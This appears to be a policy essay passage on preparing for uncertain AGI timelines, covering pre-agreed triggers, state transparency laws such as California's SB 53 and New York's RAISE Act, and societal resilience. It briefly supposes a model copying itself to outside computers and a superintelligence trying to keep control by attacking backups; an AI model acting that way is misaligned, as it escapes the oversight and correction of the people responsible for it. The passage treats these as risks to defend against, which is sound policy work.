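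There may be no clear sign that artificial general intelligence is close. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that important technologies often seem decades away, even to experts, five years before they arrive. One reader replied that AI had the opposite problem, because people had been saying it was ten years away since before he was born. Predictions have erred in both directions, so it makes sense to use several signs and expect some false alarms.

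A useful trigger would name a test, a threshold, someone independent to run the test, and an action with a deadline. For instance, if a model copied itself to outside computers in more than a tenth of trials, its developer would have a week to stop running it unsupervised. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect how to coordinate a response to one. It proposes commitments made in advance, shared protocols and permanent forums for coordination, like those for nuclear safety and pandemics.

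An agreement like this imposes almost no burden if the danger never comes, unless a false alarm triggers it, and it could save months of debate if the danger comes early. Companies might still dispute whether they had crossed the threshold, as the uncertainty over Anthropic's early-warning threshold suggests, and an agreed response is useless if nobody has prepared to carry it out.

### Published frameworks and incident reports

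Two American states have turned some of this into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which are their plans for assessing and limiting serious risks. It also protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

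If the danger never comes, companies of that size will have lost very little, and the reports will still have helped regulators deal with ordinary failures. The main risk is that paperwork replaces safety work. Amodei, who supports starting with transparency, has warned that overly prescriptive laws can become "safety theater".

Transparency laws look weak if the danger comes early. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* describes Amodei's case for starting with transparency, which is that it gives governments the evidence to write stricter rules later. The article objects that he also expected powerful AI within one or two years, which leaves legislatures little time to write those rules.

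A company can also obey both laws and still release a dangerous model, because incidents are reported only after they happen. In New York, the maximum fine for a first violation is only 0.2 percent of annual revenue, even for the smallest company covered. Illinois will also require independent audits, but only from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The AI Futures Project's latest forecast is that AI will probably have taken over AI research by then. A state could make the laws more useful at little cost by specifying which reported incidents automatically trigger outside testing.

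### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor proposed another approach in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. According to oliviahelens's summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they think governments should reduce uncertainty, build resilience and avoid drastic measures that would do harm if AI turned out to be controllable. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues went further, writing that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central". They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they do not want safety to depend on every model behaving well or on keeping models from people who would misuse them.

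*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay about research by Bernardi and colleagues, divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. If the threat is an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, avoidance means denying the attacker a suitable model, defence means securing the grid's computers, and remedy means being able to restart the grid after a complete blackout. The essay's other example of a remedy is rerunning an election after a deepfake misleads voters.

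Gans suggests making AI adoption easier to reverse, as insurance. For example, a hospital could keep enough staff in practice to work without its diagnostic program. This would help growth as well as safety. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the less likely an industry is to get stuck with AI, the sooner it should adopt it.

Backup equipment and spare staff cost more than reports do, and could cost a great deal if every industry had them. But much of the money would be well spent even if AGI never came, because storms, ordinary hackers and natural epidemics also shut down grids and fill hospitals. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience as part of how a country competes in AI. Resilience still tends to lack funding because, as Mengesha explains, a few organisations pay for it while everyone shares the benefit. Governments would probably have to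 pay for some of it or require it.

If the danger comes early, resilience should help most with limited disasters, such as a cyberattack or an engineered disease, and people can build it without predicting which AI system will cause them. It would help much less against a superintelligence trying to keep control, which could attack the backups too. Stockpiles and manual controls might still slow such a system down, but people would need another way to stop it.
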